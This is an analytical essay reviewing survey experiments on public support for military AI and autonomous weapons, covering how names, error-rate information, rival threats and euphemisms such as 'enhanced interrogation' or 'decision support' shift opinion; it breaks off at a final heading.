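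In the second experiment, 622 people read about a decision at work made by a human manager or by a system with one of six names. On a seven-point scale, average trust in a system that evaluated an employee's phone calls with customers ranged from 2.48 to 3.67, depending on its name. For a system that assigned maintenance work, the range was 4.60 to 5.28, so even the least trusted name for assigning work scored higher than the most trusted name for evaluating people. No name was consistently better. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the most favorable ratings for evaluating people and the least favorable for assigning work. Part of this variation is probably chance, because only about 44 people saw each combination of name and task.

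Langer and colleagues think that names matter most when people know nothing else about a system, and that a fact such as 95% accuracy in testing would weaken the effect. They didn't test this, but it could explain why Carpenter found so little effect, since she described what the weapons do before naming them in her first question. A bare question such as "Should the army use AI to choose targets?" gives respondents much less information, and replacing "AI" with "an algorithm" or "a computer program" might well change the answers. The effect could be larger for military AI than for office software, because Jungherr and colleagues found that support for military AI is closely related to people's general opinion of AI. No experiment has yet compared these terms for a weapon.

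### Names and real categories

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that in a 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Institute, 71% of respondents preferred that their country fight with remotely operated weapons rather than lethal autonomous ones. Respondents were told that a person decides to use lethal force with remotely operated weapons and that the system decides with autonomous ones. The two names referred to weapons that differ in who makes that decision, so the result isn't a label effect.

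Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, measured how much such categories matter with a conjoint experiment. In January 2023, 1,046 American adults each judged 20 hypothetical US strikes on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory during a conflict with Japan. The target country, weapon, chance of success and number of deaths varied randomly and independently, which let the researchers estimate the effect of each separately. Participants rated their approval from 1 to 5, and the figures below are average changes in that score.

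| Change in the strike | Change in approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber weapon instead of conventional | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical weapon instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological weapon instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear weapon instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
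| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties influenced support most. More respondents called casualties very important (71%) than weapon type (58%). But by the estimates in the table, replacing a conventional weapon with a nuclear one lowered approval more than raising deaths from "some" to "a massive amount".

The experiment mostly measures reactions to real categories of weapon and what people infer from them, so it doesn't show that the word "nuclear" is powerful in the way that "welfare" is. Everyone read a short summary of each type of weapon, and most people know that a nuclear bomb leaves radiation and could start a nuclear war, which the stated death toll doesn't capture. The death tolls were also vague enough that people could fill in the details. Going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount" lowered approval by 0.72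 for conventional strikes but by only 0.30 for nuclear ones, perhaps because many people assumed that any nuclear strike would kill a lot of people. A test of the name alone would compare "nuclear" with "atomic".

Allison and colleagues left autonomous weapons and drones to future research, so their experiment can't show where an autonomous weapon would rank. But the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues shows that people treat such weapons as a distinct category. Respondents who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less supportive of the system that destroys enemy units without human involvement, but about as supportive as other respondents of the six military uses of AI taken together. Any fears the term "killer robots" evokes therefore don't seem to extend to military AI in general.

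Jungherr and colleagues gave everyone the same descriptions and didn't test other names. They expect that people with principled objections would have resisted an offensive weapon more than the "defense system" in the study, but this prediction is about a different weapon rather than a change of name.

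## Reasons and facts given along with the question

People who want to build or ban military AI usually say what a weapon is for, who else is building it or how often it makes mistakes. These claims can change support much more than the weapon's name can, but a large change in answers doesn't show that anyone has manipulated the public.

Suppose a voter's one firm rule about drones is that the army should use whichever kind kills fewer civilians. If a pollster says that human-piloted drones make fewer mistakes, she chooses those, and if the pollster says that autonomous drones do, she chooses the autonomous ones. This is an information effect. Her answer reverses even though her opinion stays the same, and it would be odd if she ignored the information. An emphasis frame would give her no new information and would only change which of her concerns she weighs most.

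The most useful studies measure people's beliefs as well as their support, because a claim may tell people something new or only remind them of what they already believed.

### Horowitz and Carpenter on military necessity

Human Rights Watch has argued that autonomous weapons may violate the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Polls showing public opposition to these weapons therefore have some legal relevance, and Carpenter's 2013 survey seemed to be such a poll.

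In February 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz published a challenge to Carpenter's work in *Research & Politics*. He asked Americans a version of her question with no added context, and 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Other respondents were also given information about the weapons, for example that they would protect US troops, that they were more effective than the alternatives, or that they were not more effective. Support rose significantly when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that public opposition depends on context and that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

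Carpenter objected on Duck of Minerva that leading questions can almost always produce the answers a researcher wants, so the best measure of conscience is what people say without prompting. She also thought the added conditions favored the weapons, since none mentioned civilian deaths, malfunctions or a greater likelihood of war. Finally, she argued that the experiment measured when people will set aside a moral view for practical reasons, which doesn't show that they have no moral view. Similarly, she noted, some Americans become more supportive of torture when a question assumes that it will work and that a bomb is about to go off, yet most opposed it throughout the Bush years.

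In his reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz denied having claimed to measure the public conscience. He had tested whether context changes opinion, and it did. He rejected the charge of bias because some respondents read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He didn't include a condition in which they were less effective, since Carpenter had already shown that most people start out opposed and he expected such a condition to increase opposition. He also pointed out that a question without context has problems, since someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, and the answer won't show whether autonomy mattered.

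Carpenter wrote that 50% remained opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective, which is puzzling because only 48% opposed them with no context. The 50% may average over several conditions, including those in which the weapons had no advantage, or the new information may have mostly won over people who had been unsure. Either way, the figure doesn't show that opponents stayed opposed after reading the strongest argument for the weapons.

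The effectiveness conditions are best read as testing an information effect, since respondents learned something about the weapon that they couldn't have known. The condition about protecting troops is closer to an emphasis frame. In Carpenter's 2013 survey, the vast majority of people who supported autonomous weapons gave protecting US forces as their reason, unprompted. For people like them, Horowitz's sentence contained a reason they already had, though it may have been new to others.

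Carpenter and Horowitz were partly answering different questions. A survey without context shows how people react to the weapons now, while an experiment shows how they would react under stated conditions. Carpenter was right that testing conditions favorable to the weapons can't show how far support would fall under unfavorable ones. But her preferred method doesn't produce opinions free of assumptions, because people given no facts about a weapon make their own guesses.

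### Errors, responsibility and dignity

Those guesses matter a great deal, according to *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka with 999 American adults in June 2022. Participants read about a United Nations-backed operation against Boko Haram, a militant group in Nigeria. They said which drone a commander should send to strike a suspected training camp in a village, one whose human pilot picks the target or one whose computer program does. Because both options were armed drones on the same mission, the design largely avoids Horowitz's problem of mixing up dislike of autonomy with dislike of weapons.

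Only 7% of people who read nothing further chose the autonomous drone. Three other groups also read how often each drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents, according to data from past operations. The article reports the differences between groups as odds ratios, where the odds are the share who chose the autonomous drone divided by the share who didn't. The odds were 7/93, or 0.075, in the first group. They were 2.011 times as high, or 0.151, when the two drones had equal error rates, which corresponds to a share of about 13%. The same calculation gives approximate shares for the other groups.

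| Stated risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| None stated | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the human-piloted drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the human-piloted drone | about 66% |

The jump from about 13% to about 61% is one of the largest effects in research on opinion about autonomous weapons. It is an effect of information, because only the error rates changed while the name, the mission and the enemy stayed the same.

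In a separate survey, 300 Americans read the version with no stated risk and guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its targets about 55% of the time, compared with about 37% for the human-piloted one. Much of the opposition in the first group therefore probably came from a belief that autonomous drones make more mistakes. People answering Carpenter's neutral question, which gave no error rates, could have made the same assumption.

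Beliefs about errors don't fully explain the preference for a human pilot. When the two drones had equal error rates, roughly 87% still wanted the human pilot. Even when the human-piloted drone was more likely to hit civilians, about four in ten people chose it. Some participants said that a human should make any decision to kill, or that computers have no compassion. But most people in the first group who preferred the human pilot gave reasons related to mistakes.

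The experiment also overstates how much people would come to support the weapons in practice. Participants had to choose one of two drones and couldn't reject the strike, so 61% choosing the autonomous drone doesn't mean that 61% want the army to have it. A forced choice also means that a small difference in risk will switch the answer of a participant who cares mainly about civilian deaths and sees little other difference between the drones.

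The researchers also told one group that the drones were equally risky and that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. This group was about as likely to choose the autonomous drone as people told only about the equal risk. With roughly 195 people in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only a rise of about 10 points or more, so a small effect is still possible. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to choose one. This suggests that a lack of accountability may not be what puts people off autonomous drones, in which case promising it may not help much.

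Dignity, the idea that death by algorithm treats a person as an object, had a weaker and less certain role. The team contacted participants again a month later, and 836 answered questions such as whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans. Those more concerned about dignity had been less likely to choose the autonomous drone. This is a correlation, and the dignity questions came close to asking about autonomous weapons directly. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, although 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. The link between dignity concerns and choices also weakened when the human-piloted drone was riskier, perhaps because some people were willing to set the concern aside to save civilians.

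The article concludes that the public will support autonomous weapons if they prove better than human-operated ones at telling civilians from fighters. That goes a little too far, because participants accepted the error rates as part of a story. Real evidence would probably come from a manufacturer or an army, and many people would doubt it. The experiment shows what people would choose if they believed the claim, not how many would believe it. A government could win support the same way by making up a low error rate, but the problem would then be a false claim rather than clever wording, and the right response would be to check the facts.

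### The same test in four countries

The experiment's participants were all American, and the target was a militant group, which may make any weapon look more acceptable. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, addressed both limitations with an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied the risk of error and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

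*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from Peace Research Center Prague, where several of the researchers work, reports that information about errors had similar effects in all four countries and that the type of enemy had no significant effect. Overall support was higher in China than in the other three. The finding about the type of enemy makes it less likely that Americans chose the more accurate drone only because terrorists were the target. The results also weigh against the idea that people respond to any detail a pollster adds. Changing the enemy had little effect, even though "terrorist" is a loaded word, while changing the risk to civilians had a clear effect.

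### When a rival builds the weapons first

Support also rises when a question describes a threat from abroad. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults between April 25 and May 5, 2025, with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Gallup) that 48% opposed the US developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When the question included the condition that other nations had developed such weapons first, 53% supported it and 32% opposed it. Strong support about doubled to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. The Axios headline names China, but Gallup's account mentions only other nations.

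A 2018 survey of adult internet users by researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, found a similar change. 30% wanted AI technologies developed for warfare and 39% didn't. If adversaries were already developing them, 45% were in favor and 25% were against. Support rose by 15 points, compared with 14 in Gallup's 2025 survey, although people had far more experience of AI by then.

The rival clause changes the situation that people are judging. Someone can consistently want no country to have autonomous weapons and not want their own country to be the only one without them. If the same people answered both Gallup questions, the second answer doesn't contradict the first, and at least 14% of Americans support the weapons only if another country builds them first. The result is therefore mainly an information effect, with a hypothetical fact in place of a real one.

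For some respondents, though, the clause may have been closer to an emphasis frame. In the same survey, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the US within 20 years. Many of them probably already assumed that rivals were working on such weapons, so the clause mostly reminded them of it. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a survey of 2,500 Americans, finds that people who perceive more competition from other countries are more supportive of autonomous weapons, which is consistent with both readings.

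The condition matters for policy too. A University of Maryland poll in the summer of 2025 gave 1,202 adults briefings and the strongest arguments on both sides. Afterwards, 74% wanted the US to work toward a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. This can be consistent with Gallup's 53%, because a treaty would also bind the rivals. Someone who would match rivals' weapons has good reason to prefer an agreement under which nobody builds them. A politician who quotes only the 53% leaves out the treaty option, which Gallup's scenario didn't include.

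### Moral reminders about drone strikes

In 2022, Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein tested how unfavorable information, the kind Carpenter had found missing, affects support for strikes by conventional drones (*Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, 2025). They surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany. Everyone read a news-style story about their own government's plan to attack an al Qaeda base in Yemen, and rated whether it should go ahead, from 1 (definitely should not) to 7 (definitely should).

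The first group read that paratroopers would attack, and gave the plan an average score of 3.77. A second group read that drones would attack, and gave it 4.00. A third group also read that no military personnel would be at risk, and gave it 4.06, a difference from the second group that could easily be due to chance.

People did take in the sentence about military personnel, however. They also estimated how likely the attack was to kill some of their country's troops, again on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.07 for the paratroopers, 3.99 for the drones and 3.46 for the drones with the extra sentence. The extra sentence lowered the estimate but didn't increase support for the strike. The two drone groups had about 1,100 people each, so an effect on support larger than about a quarter of a point is unlikely.

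The researchers suggest that aversion to military casualties may matter more in the United States, because of Vietnam and the wars since. They note that testing this would require repeating the experiment there. A simpler explanation is that most people already know drones have no pilot on board, so the sentence only made them a little surer. An argument about protecting soldiers might raise support more for a weapon whose benefits are less obvious.

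Two more groups read the sentence about the absence of risk to personnel plus one of two "legal and ethical" reminders. The first was that drone strikes have often killed civilians, and the second was that the people under attack behaved like terrorists but might not be confirmed terrorists. Compared with the group that read only the sentence about personnel, the reminders lowered support by 0.27 and 0.23 standard deviations, or roughly half a point on the seven-point scale. The second reminder had no clear effect in one of the two Italian samples.

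The article calls these reminders ethical and moral framing, but neither contains a moral argument or a moral word. The first is about past strikes and may have been familiar to many readers, so its effect is probably a mixture of information and emphasis. The second changes the facts of the attack, because bombing people who may be innocent isn't the same act as bombing known terrorists. A drop in support after reading it is therefore an information effect. So the result doesn't show whether moral language alone would turn people against drones. To find out, researchers would have to keep the stated casualties the same and vary only whether the text calls them a moral wrong.

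### What the system does

In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, which Ipsos ran in January 2026, every respondent rated the same six uses on a scale from 1 to 7. The differences between uses therefore come from what the AI system does and how the item describes it, not from a change in wording between groups. The six items cross lethality with how much of the decision the AI system makes.

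| | AI informs a decision | AI makes recommendations, a human decides | AI acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-lethal** | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| **Lethal** | Identifies possible targets for air strikes | Suggests attack options during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units |

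Support for the lethal uses fell with each step up in autonomy, while the three non-lethal uses scored about the same regardless of autonomy. Even the least popular use, the system that destroys enemy units by itself, averaged below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom (3.89). Differences between countries were modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in overall support. The rest was between people in the same country.

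The items aren't perfectly matched, though. Only the one about destroying enemy units states that there is no human intervention. The drones that disrupt communications are meant to be just as autonomous, but a respondent could easily picture a human supervising them. This might explain part of why autonomy seemed to matter more for lethal uses. Whether a use seems lethal also depends partly on how it is described. An army that finds a supply route in satellite images may well bomb it, so "identifies enemy supply routes" and "identifies targets for air strikes" could describe the same software. A split-ballot experiment that gave each description to half the sample would show how much of the gap comes from the stated purpose.

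Belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support for military AI. Each extra point of this belief on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each point of hawkishness. Even for the system that kills by itself, principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions predicted answers only about a quarter as strongly as belief in AI's benefits did.

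People who saw greater risks from AI were slightly more supportive of its military use (0.10 per point), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They may see AI as powerful and not want their country to face rivals without it, which would fit the Gallup result. Or their risk ratings may partly measure how important they think AI is. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right.

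### Hopeful and fearful messages about AI

If support for military AI depends so much on opinions of AI in general, a message about AI might change support for its military uses without mentioning the military. The best available comparison is *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), an experiment with 1,936 Americans in March 2020. One group read a "social progress" frame, which said that some people believe AI can make us safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read a "Pandora's box" frame, which said that some people believe AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. A third group read both frames and a fourth read neither. Everyone then said whether they supported developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI.

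These messages are close to pure emphasis frames, since they consist of sweeping claims attributed to unnamed people, with no checkable facts. On a scale from 0 to 4, support averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful message, 2.41 among those who read the fearful one, 2.55 among those who read both and 2.50 among those who read neither. The gap between the hopeful and fearful groups was statistically significant but small, and neither differed significantly from the group that read no message. With about 480 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.16 or more, so it may have missed a real effect of about 0.1 from each message.

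The experiment also varied pictures. Images of friendly robots, voice assistants or film villains had no clear effect alone, but did when combined with the text. Support ranged from 2.70 for the hopeful message with Alexa and Siri to 2.22 for the fearful message with the villains from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. Those are the highest and lowest of 16 combinations with about 120 people in each, so the difference is probably somewhat inflated.

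A rough calculation suggests that little of this effect would carry over to military AI. The gap of 0.18 between the two messages equals about 0.27 points on a seven-point scale. If the messages changed belief in AI's benefits by that much, and if the 0.45 in the nine-country survey were a causal effect, support for military AI would change by about 0.12 points out of 7. Both assumptions are generous, and the first would be wrong if the messages changed people's mood more than their beliefs. Years of good or bad experience with AI could have a much larger effect than a single sentence.

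## Euphemism in weapons policy

Information about error rates and reminders of civilian deaths changed support for drone strikes, so an official could also win support by choosing words that keep such facts out of mind. Critics have long accused governments of doing this with euphemisms, mild or technical terms used in place of blunt ones. The usual example is "collateral damage" for dead civilians. A dysphemism is the reverse, a harsh term used in place of a neutral one.

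The critics' argument seems to need four claims:

1. The public learns about weapons mainly through official words.
2. People who hear a mild word think less about killing than people who hear a blunt one.
3. They therefore approve more of the weapon or the attack.
4. They don't notice the word's influence, so they don't correct for it.

If all four are true, a government can win consent to violence that the public would reject if someone described it plainly.

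### Orwell, Cohn and Bandura

George Orwell made the classic criticism of political euphemism in his 1946 essay *Politics and the English Language*. He wrote that armies bomb villages and drive out the inhabitants, and governments call it "pacification". Speakers need such words, he argued, if they want to "name things without calling up mental pictures of them". He gave examples but no evidence that the words affected anyone. He thought bad language dulled the minds of the people who used it as well as those of their audience.

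Carol Cohn attended a summer workshop on nuclear strategy in 1984 and then spent a year among "defense intellectuals", the civilian experts who work out how a country might deter or fight a nuclear war. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) reports that they said "countervalue attacks" when they meant burning cities. They called a strike on the enemy's missiles and command centers "surgically clean". By one government estimate, such a strike would kill between 2 million and 20 million people immediately. Cohn liked many of these men and found them humorous and decent, so she didn't think cruelty explained how they talked. She learned the vocabulary, enjoyed using it and became less frightened of nuclear war.

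Her account is vivid, but it is one observer's report with no comparison group. She spent that year with persuasive colleagues who had thought about nuclear war for decades, and their arguments might have calmed her as much as their vocabulary did. Her experience among people who spoke this language all day is also weak evidence of how a voter would react to hearing "surgical strike" once on the news.

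According to the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, people usually avoid doing harm because they would condemn themselves for it, but euphemism and certain other habits of thought suppress that self-condemnation. Ethics Unwrapped's *Working the System* quotes Bandura's claim that the acceptability of activities "can differ markedly depending on what those activities are called". The Decision Lab's *Drone Policy (2/3)* applies the theory to drone strikes and gives "servicing the target" as an example of a phrase that makes bombing easier to justify. But the theory is mainly about people who do harm, such as drone crews. Voters have less guilt to avoid, so the same words may not affect them as strongly.

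### Who supplies the words

When a weapon has organized opponents, the public often hears their terms as well as the official ones. The Pentagon called the neutron bomb an "enhanced radiation device", but the antinuclear movement called it "the ultimate capitalist weapon" because it was meant to kill people while leaving nearby buildings standing. When Ronald Reagan named the ten-warhead MX missile "the Peacekeeper", even defense analysts scorned the name, according to Cohn, though they called the missile a "damage limitation weapon". The best-known name for autonomous weapons, "killer robots", came from campaigners. The government doesn't always pick the milder term either. One example is "Department of War", a name the Washington Post praised.

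The claim is more plausible for targeting software, because much of it is secret and reporters may have to repeat the military's description or wait for a leak. Even here, readers see more than the official wording. News reports in 2026 linked US air strikes on Iran to AI-enabled target selection and also covered civilian casualties. A researcher could test the claim by counting how often news stories use the official term for a system, a critic's term, or just a description of what it does.

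### What a mild word changes in the hearer

Orwell's idea that mild words prevent mental pictures is hard to test directly, but a few experiments come close. Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce (2011), in *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity*, had people read aloud swear words, euphemisms for them and neutral words, and measured their arousal through the skin. Swear words produced the largest response. They suggest that people learn to associate the sound of a swear word with a feeling, and that a euphemism expresses a similar idea without that trigger. If this applies to weapons, someone who hears that a drone "neutralized" a man may know that he is dead but feel less about it. But "killed" isn't a taboo word, so the difference may be much smaller.

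Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026), in *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, recorded the brain activity of 38 people who read short stories in Russian. Each of the 40 stories had three endings that differed in a critical word. In one story, a blood donor whose doctor asks about his HIV status lies about it (blunt), conceals it (mild) or talks about it (harmless). On a scale from 0 (no violation) to 5 (severe), the average rating was 4.09 for the blunt version, 3.61 for the mild one and 0.74 for the harmless one. The mild word therefore removed about a seventh of the gap between the blunt and harmless versions, and readers still condemned the act.

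The timing of the brain responses suggests that people understood what had happened despite the mild word. Between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the word appeared, when the brain responds to words that don't fit their context, responses to the mild and blunt words did not reliably differ. Between 500 and 700 milliseconds, the response to the blunt word was larger, which the researchers interpret as extra effort to re-evaluate the event. But harmless words also produced a larger late response than the euphemisms did, which is a problem for that interpretation. The researchers suggest that the harmless endings stood out among so many bad ones, which is possible but isn't what they predicted. Some of the 0.48-point gap may also be a reasonable response to a slightly different act, since the donor could conceal something without lying by refusing to answer.

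Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) review a more direct test of whether wording changes which thoughts come to mind. Students read about a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of either free speech or public order, then had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. If the free-speech story had made thoughts of freedom more accessible, its readers should have recognized "liberty" faster, but they didn't. The framing instead changed how important students considered free speech and public order. The study tested an emphasis frame rather than a euphemism, so it doesn't refute Orwell, but it does show that people's judgments can change without any measurable change in which ideas come to mind.

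The critics' claim is therefore probably wrong as stated. People who hear a mild word seem to understand the act about as well as others, but rate it as somewhat less serious.

### "Torture" and "enhanced interrogation"

The closest experiments to weapons policy are about the interrogation of terrorism suspects. The psychologists Kimberly Rios and Dominik Mischkowski ran five of them, with 3,179 participants in total (Ohio University, 2019). In the first, 293 people read an article that described the treatment of suspects in identical terms, under a headline that called it either "torture" or "enhanced interrogation". Readers of the "torture" version were more negative about the practices and more willing to sign a petition against them. The result was the same in a nationally representative sample of 1,050 people.

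Everyone read the same description, so this is much closer to a pure label effect than most wording experiments. Ohio University's account doesn't include the size of the gaps, but with about 146 people per headline, a difference has to reach nearly a quarter of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. That is about the size of the drop in support that Alparone and colleagues found when they reminded Europeans that drone strikes have often killed civilians.

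The fifth experiment, with 1,223 people, added the labels "interrogation" and "harsh interrogation". Both produced about as much approval as "enhanced interrogation", which suggests that the word "torture" lowered support more than the euphemism raised it. With about 300 people per label, the experiment could have missed differences of up to roughly a fifth of a standard deviation among the three milder labels. On this evidence, the Bush administration gained little by adding "enhanced", but it gained a lot if journalists avoided the word "torture".

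Whether "torture" is a harsher name or simply the correct one is a separate question. Torture is a crime under US and international law, so readers may also have inferred from the headline that someone had judged the treatment to be criminal. If so, some of the effect came from that information.

According to the paper's abstract, which Ohio Forum reprints, the label had its effect through readers' judgments of severity, their own distress and their empathy for the suspect. The effect was slightly stronger among conservatives than among liberals. Three of the experiments took place in the weeks after the Senate published its 2014 report on the CIA's treatment of suspects, when the word was in dispute, but the last two had the same result two years later.

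### Other mild words

*Controlling the narrative*, by Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021), covers a wider range of acts. In its four studies, 1,906 American participants read statements that used either an agreeable or a disagreeable term, such as "meat processing plant" or "slaughterhouse" for a person's workplace. They judged the acts more favorably when they read the agreeable term. *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) gives "neutralizing" for "killing" as another example.

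In the fourth study, some participants also read facts about the event, which reduced the influence of the wording but didn't eliminate it. This supports the suggestion by Langer and colleagues that the name of a computer system matters most to people who know nothing else about it. It also suggests that some of the original effect came from guessing. Someone who reads only that soldiers "neutralized" a man might think they captured him, and so judge the act more favorably.

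Stanley and Neck (2025), in *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments*, found a similar pattern for bribery and fraud among 3,081 participants. Mild labels made wrongdoing seem less severe and reduced people's wish to punish it. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the researchers got participants to reinterpret the mild label as the blunt one. The remaining effect is harder to explain as guessing, because these participants had received an explicit correction.

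Some euphemisms don't soften people's reactions. *"Special needs" is an ineffective euphemism* reaches this conclusion about a common term for disability. A mild term may lose its mildness by taking on the reputation of what it names. This may have happened to "collateral damage", which people now mostly cite as an example of official evasion. Few or no experiments seem to have compared "collateral damage" with "dead civilians", or "targeted killing" with "assassination", while keeping the facts the same, so the effect of these terms on public support is mostly guesswork.

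### Whether people notice

Participants in the studies by Walker and colleagues judged both the agreeable and the disagreeable descriptions to be largely truthful and easy to tell apart from lies. They also rated speakers who used such terms as considerably more moral and trustworthy than liars. This should make euphemisms attractive to politicians, since they bring some of the benefit of a lie with much less damage to the speaker's reputation.

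But the result doesn't show that people fail to notice the euphemism. A person can recognize "meat processing plant" as a euphemism and still consider it true. The participants also had little reason for suspicion, because the events were fictional and they didn't know who the speakers were or what they stood to gain. Walker acknowledges this limitation. When the Pentagon describes a weapon, the public knows who is speaking and roughly what the Pentagon wants.

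Later work suggests that people do notice strategic wording when they care about the subject. *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023), a dissertation with eight experiments and 4,828 participants, includes tests of partisan wording. For example, a speaker might say that a law would "expand voting rights" or "reduce election security", while a neutral speaker would say that it relaxes voter ID requirements and expands voting by mail. Partisans trusted speakers who used their own side's terms more than they trusted neutral speakers, and saw speakers who used the other side's terms as untrustworthy, immoral and closed-minded. If military AI becomes as partisan as voting law, a mild official term could divide the public in the same way.

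### Lushenko on dehumanized targets

Some critics think the technology itself, not just the words for it, makes killing easier to accept. Campaigners against autonomous weapons warn that these weapons reduce people "to data points". Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, argue that this dehumanization is real. Experiments could test whether the public comes to see the targets of such weapons as less human and supports strikes more as a result.

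*Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) describes a survey experiment on US drone strikes. The article gives the design and expected results but no findings. A representative sample of Americans saw the targets described or pictured in different ways, and learned that either a human operator or a machine made the decision. The team also ran the survey in Israel to see whether the war in Gaza had changed how people respond.

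Lushenko distinguishes between comparing people to animals, which provokes contempt, and treating them as objects or data, which produces indifference. He expects images that present people as objects or data to affect support more than words that compare them to animals. If the animal comparisons appear only in text and the object-like presentation only in images, a difference in support could come from either the type of dehumanization or the use of images.

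In earlier experiments by Lushenko and his co-authors, changing a target's skin color, location, sex or gender role did not raise support for US drone strikes. Support was highest in the control groups, which didn't get these details. Lushenko takes this to mean that people become less willing to support a strike as they learn more about the target. If he is right, an official who wants support can say very little about the target instead of using dehumanizing words or euphemisms. But respondents may also have become more cautious because a question that mentions race or sex seems to be about discrimination.

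### The official vocabulary of human control

The most important official terms for military AI concern who decides to use force, and they aren't softer words for killing. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack, though the phrase might give that impression. The weapons it covers include some that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

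There is a serious argument for requiring only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, as the Pentagon does. A ship's missile defenses may have seconds to react, so the meaningful human decision is whether to switch them on, while a strike on a house allows hours of review. A single fixed rule would be too strict for the first or too loose for the second. But "appropriate" doesn't tell an outsider what the Pentagon has ruled out. A survey could measure how misleading the phrase is by quoting the policy and asking whether it allows a weapon to attack without anyone approving the target. If most people say no, the phrase is falsely reassuring, whatever its drafters intended.

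"Human in the loop" is more definite, since it normally means the weapon can't fire until a person acts. But the public can't tell from the phrase how much that person knows or how long they have to decide. An article in the magazine Commonweal argues that as AI increases the number of attacks, the human may become "little more than a rubber stamp".

"Decision support" is the broadest of the three terms. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gives the example of a tool that scans a camera feed and draws a soldier's attention to weapons, camouflage or military vehicles. The term also covers software that plans fuel deliveries and software that draws up a list of buildings to bomb.

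### A system that proposes air-strike targets

Suppose an army uses software that searches satellite images and intercepted calls to propose targets for air strikes, and an officer approves or rejects each one. The army calls the software a "decision-support system", while critics call it "AI that picks who to bomb". Neither description is plainly false, so it isn't obvious which side is distorting the facts.

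How much the officers decide depends on how long they have to review each proposal, which neither name indicates. In an invented example, five officers each review proposals for ten hours a day, or 3,000 minutes in total. If the software makes 200 proposals a day, they have 15 minutes for each, enough to look at the images again, ask another analyst and check who lives nearby. If it makes 10,000, they have 18 seconds for each. The name, the software and the formal rule that a human approves each strike are the same in both cases, but in the second the software makes most of the decision.

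An officer with 15 minutes to review each proposal may still approve everything, out of trust in the software or fear of letting an enemy escape. The share of bad proposals that officers catch is therefore a better measure than review time. "Decision support" is a fair description if officers reject eight of every ten mistaken proposals, but if they reject none, it is a euphemism and the critics' version is closer to the truth. Armies may not know this share, because evidence that a target was a mistake often comes after the strike, if at all.

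What officials call a weapon could matter a good deal to public support. In an experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, few Americans chose the autonomous drone unless they read that it made fewer mistakes, so officials have good reason to describe a system as one in which a human decides.

A split-ballot experiment could measure how much the name itself affects support. Half the sample would read about a "decision-support system" and half about a "target-selection system". Within each half, some people would get only the name, and others would also learn how many targets the software proposes and how long an officer has to check each one. If the work by Walker and colleagues applies here, the gap in support between the two names should be smaller among people who know these facts. With 500 people in each of the four groups, the gap would have to shrink by about 12 points or more to be detected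 reliably. The survey should also ask respondents who they think chooses the targets, since critics worry that the name gives people a false belief about this. It could also measure blame, as Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) do in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*. Their three experiments vary how autonomous a system is and measure support, trust, and how much people blame the drone operator when a mistake kills civilians. "Decision support" might shift blame onto the approving officer even if it doesn't change support for the system.

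### Precise terms, blunt names and lost trust

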